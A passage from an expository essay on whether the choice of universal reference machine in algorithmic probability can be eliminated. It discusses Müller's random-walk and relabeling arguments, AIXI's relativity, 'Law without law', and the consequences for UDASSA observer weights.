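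The walk has no long-run distribution over all the universal computers. Müller constructed an endless chain of them along which the probability of moving from each computer to the next quickly approaches one, so the walk has a positive chance of following the chain forever. He compares these computers to a computer virus, because each mostly simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

He also found a deeper reason for the failure. If any computable rule that swaps strings, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, is applied to the outputs of all the computers, each computer becomes another computer, but the pattern of which ones simulate which stays the same. Weights based on that pattern must therefore give a string the same probability as the string it is swapped with. Since different rules can swap a string with infinitely many others, its probability would have to be zero.

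Some smaller sets of computers do have a long-run distribution, but renaming the outputs of a whole set gives another set that is just as good. Müller concludes that this ambiguity will arise in every attempt to remove the constant. For observers, the renaming could swap the labels of room 1 and room 1,000,000. The machines that gave the first Joe a short address would then give the last Joe that short address instead. Penalizing running time helps little, since swapping two room numbers takes very few steps.

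We could still average over the machines by giving each a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the length of its interpreter on U. These weights have a finite sum, but they depend on U, and the resulting average is within a constant factor of M on U, so we would still be choosing U as the reference machine.

### Accepting the choice

The last response is to stop looking for the right machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because AIXI with a badly chosen machine can get nearly the lowest possible intelligence score when the score is defined using another machine. Müller's *Law without law* (2017) goes further and makes the dependence part of a physical theory. In this theory, an observer's next state is random, each universal machine gives its own distribution over that state, and the theory predicts only what holds under all of them.

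He compares this with the move from Newtonian mechanics, which determines what a particle will do, to quantum theory, which gives only probabilities. His own theory gives up exact probabilities too and keeps only a set of them. We may pick any machine, but we can't change it as new data arrive, because the theory would then be empty. If a computable regularity has held often enough, every machine gives a high probability that it will continue, though how often is enough depends on the machine.

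This works for long experiences with stable patterns, but very little about locating observers passes the test. Any finite lead of one observer over another, including every lead in the tables above, disappears on some machine. McQueen and Müller discuss a case in which a surgeon separates the halves of a patient's brain and puts them in two bodies. The critic of Müller's theory says it gives each successor a probability of about one half, because the two continuations are about equally easy to compress. But on some universal machine one continuation is much easier to compress than the other, so by the theory's own rule the one half is not a prediction. The paper's defence of the theory includes the admission that it "does not quite give you concrete numbers" in such cases.

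Müller can accept this more easily than a supporter of UDASSA, because he denies that a person is any particular one of several identical copies and so doesn't need a weight for each copy. UDASSA depends on those weights, since it implies that people should expect to be patterns with high weights.

A time charge also increases the disagreement between people who accept that the choice of machine is subjective. Under M, two people with different machines disagree about any experience by at most a fixed factor. Under separate charging, if one prefers a tape and the other prefers random access, they disagree about the address bridge by 291 bits, in addition to the bits for the interpreter, and the difference would be larger in a larger world. Neither has made a mistake. If the weights measure how much each observer matters, as some of UDASSA's supporters propose, the two people care about different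 observers.
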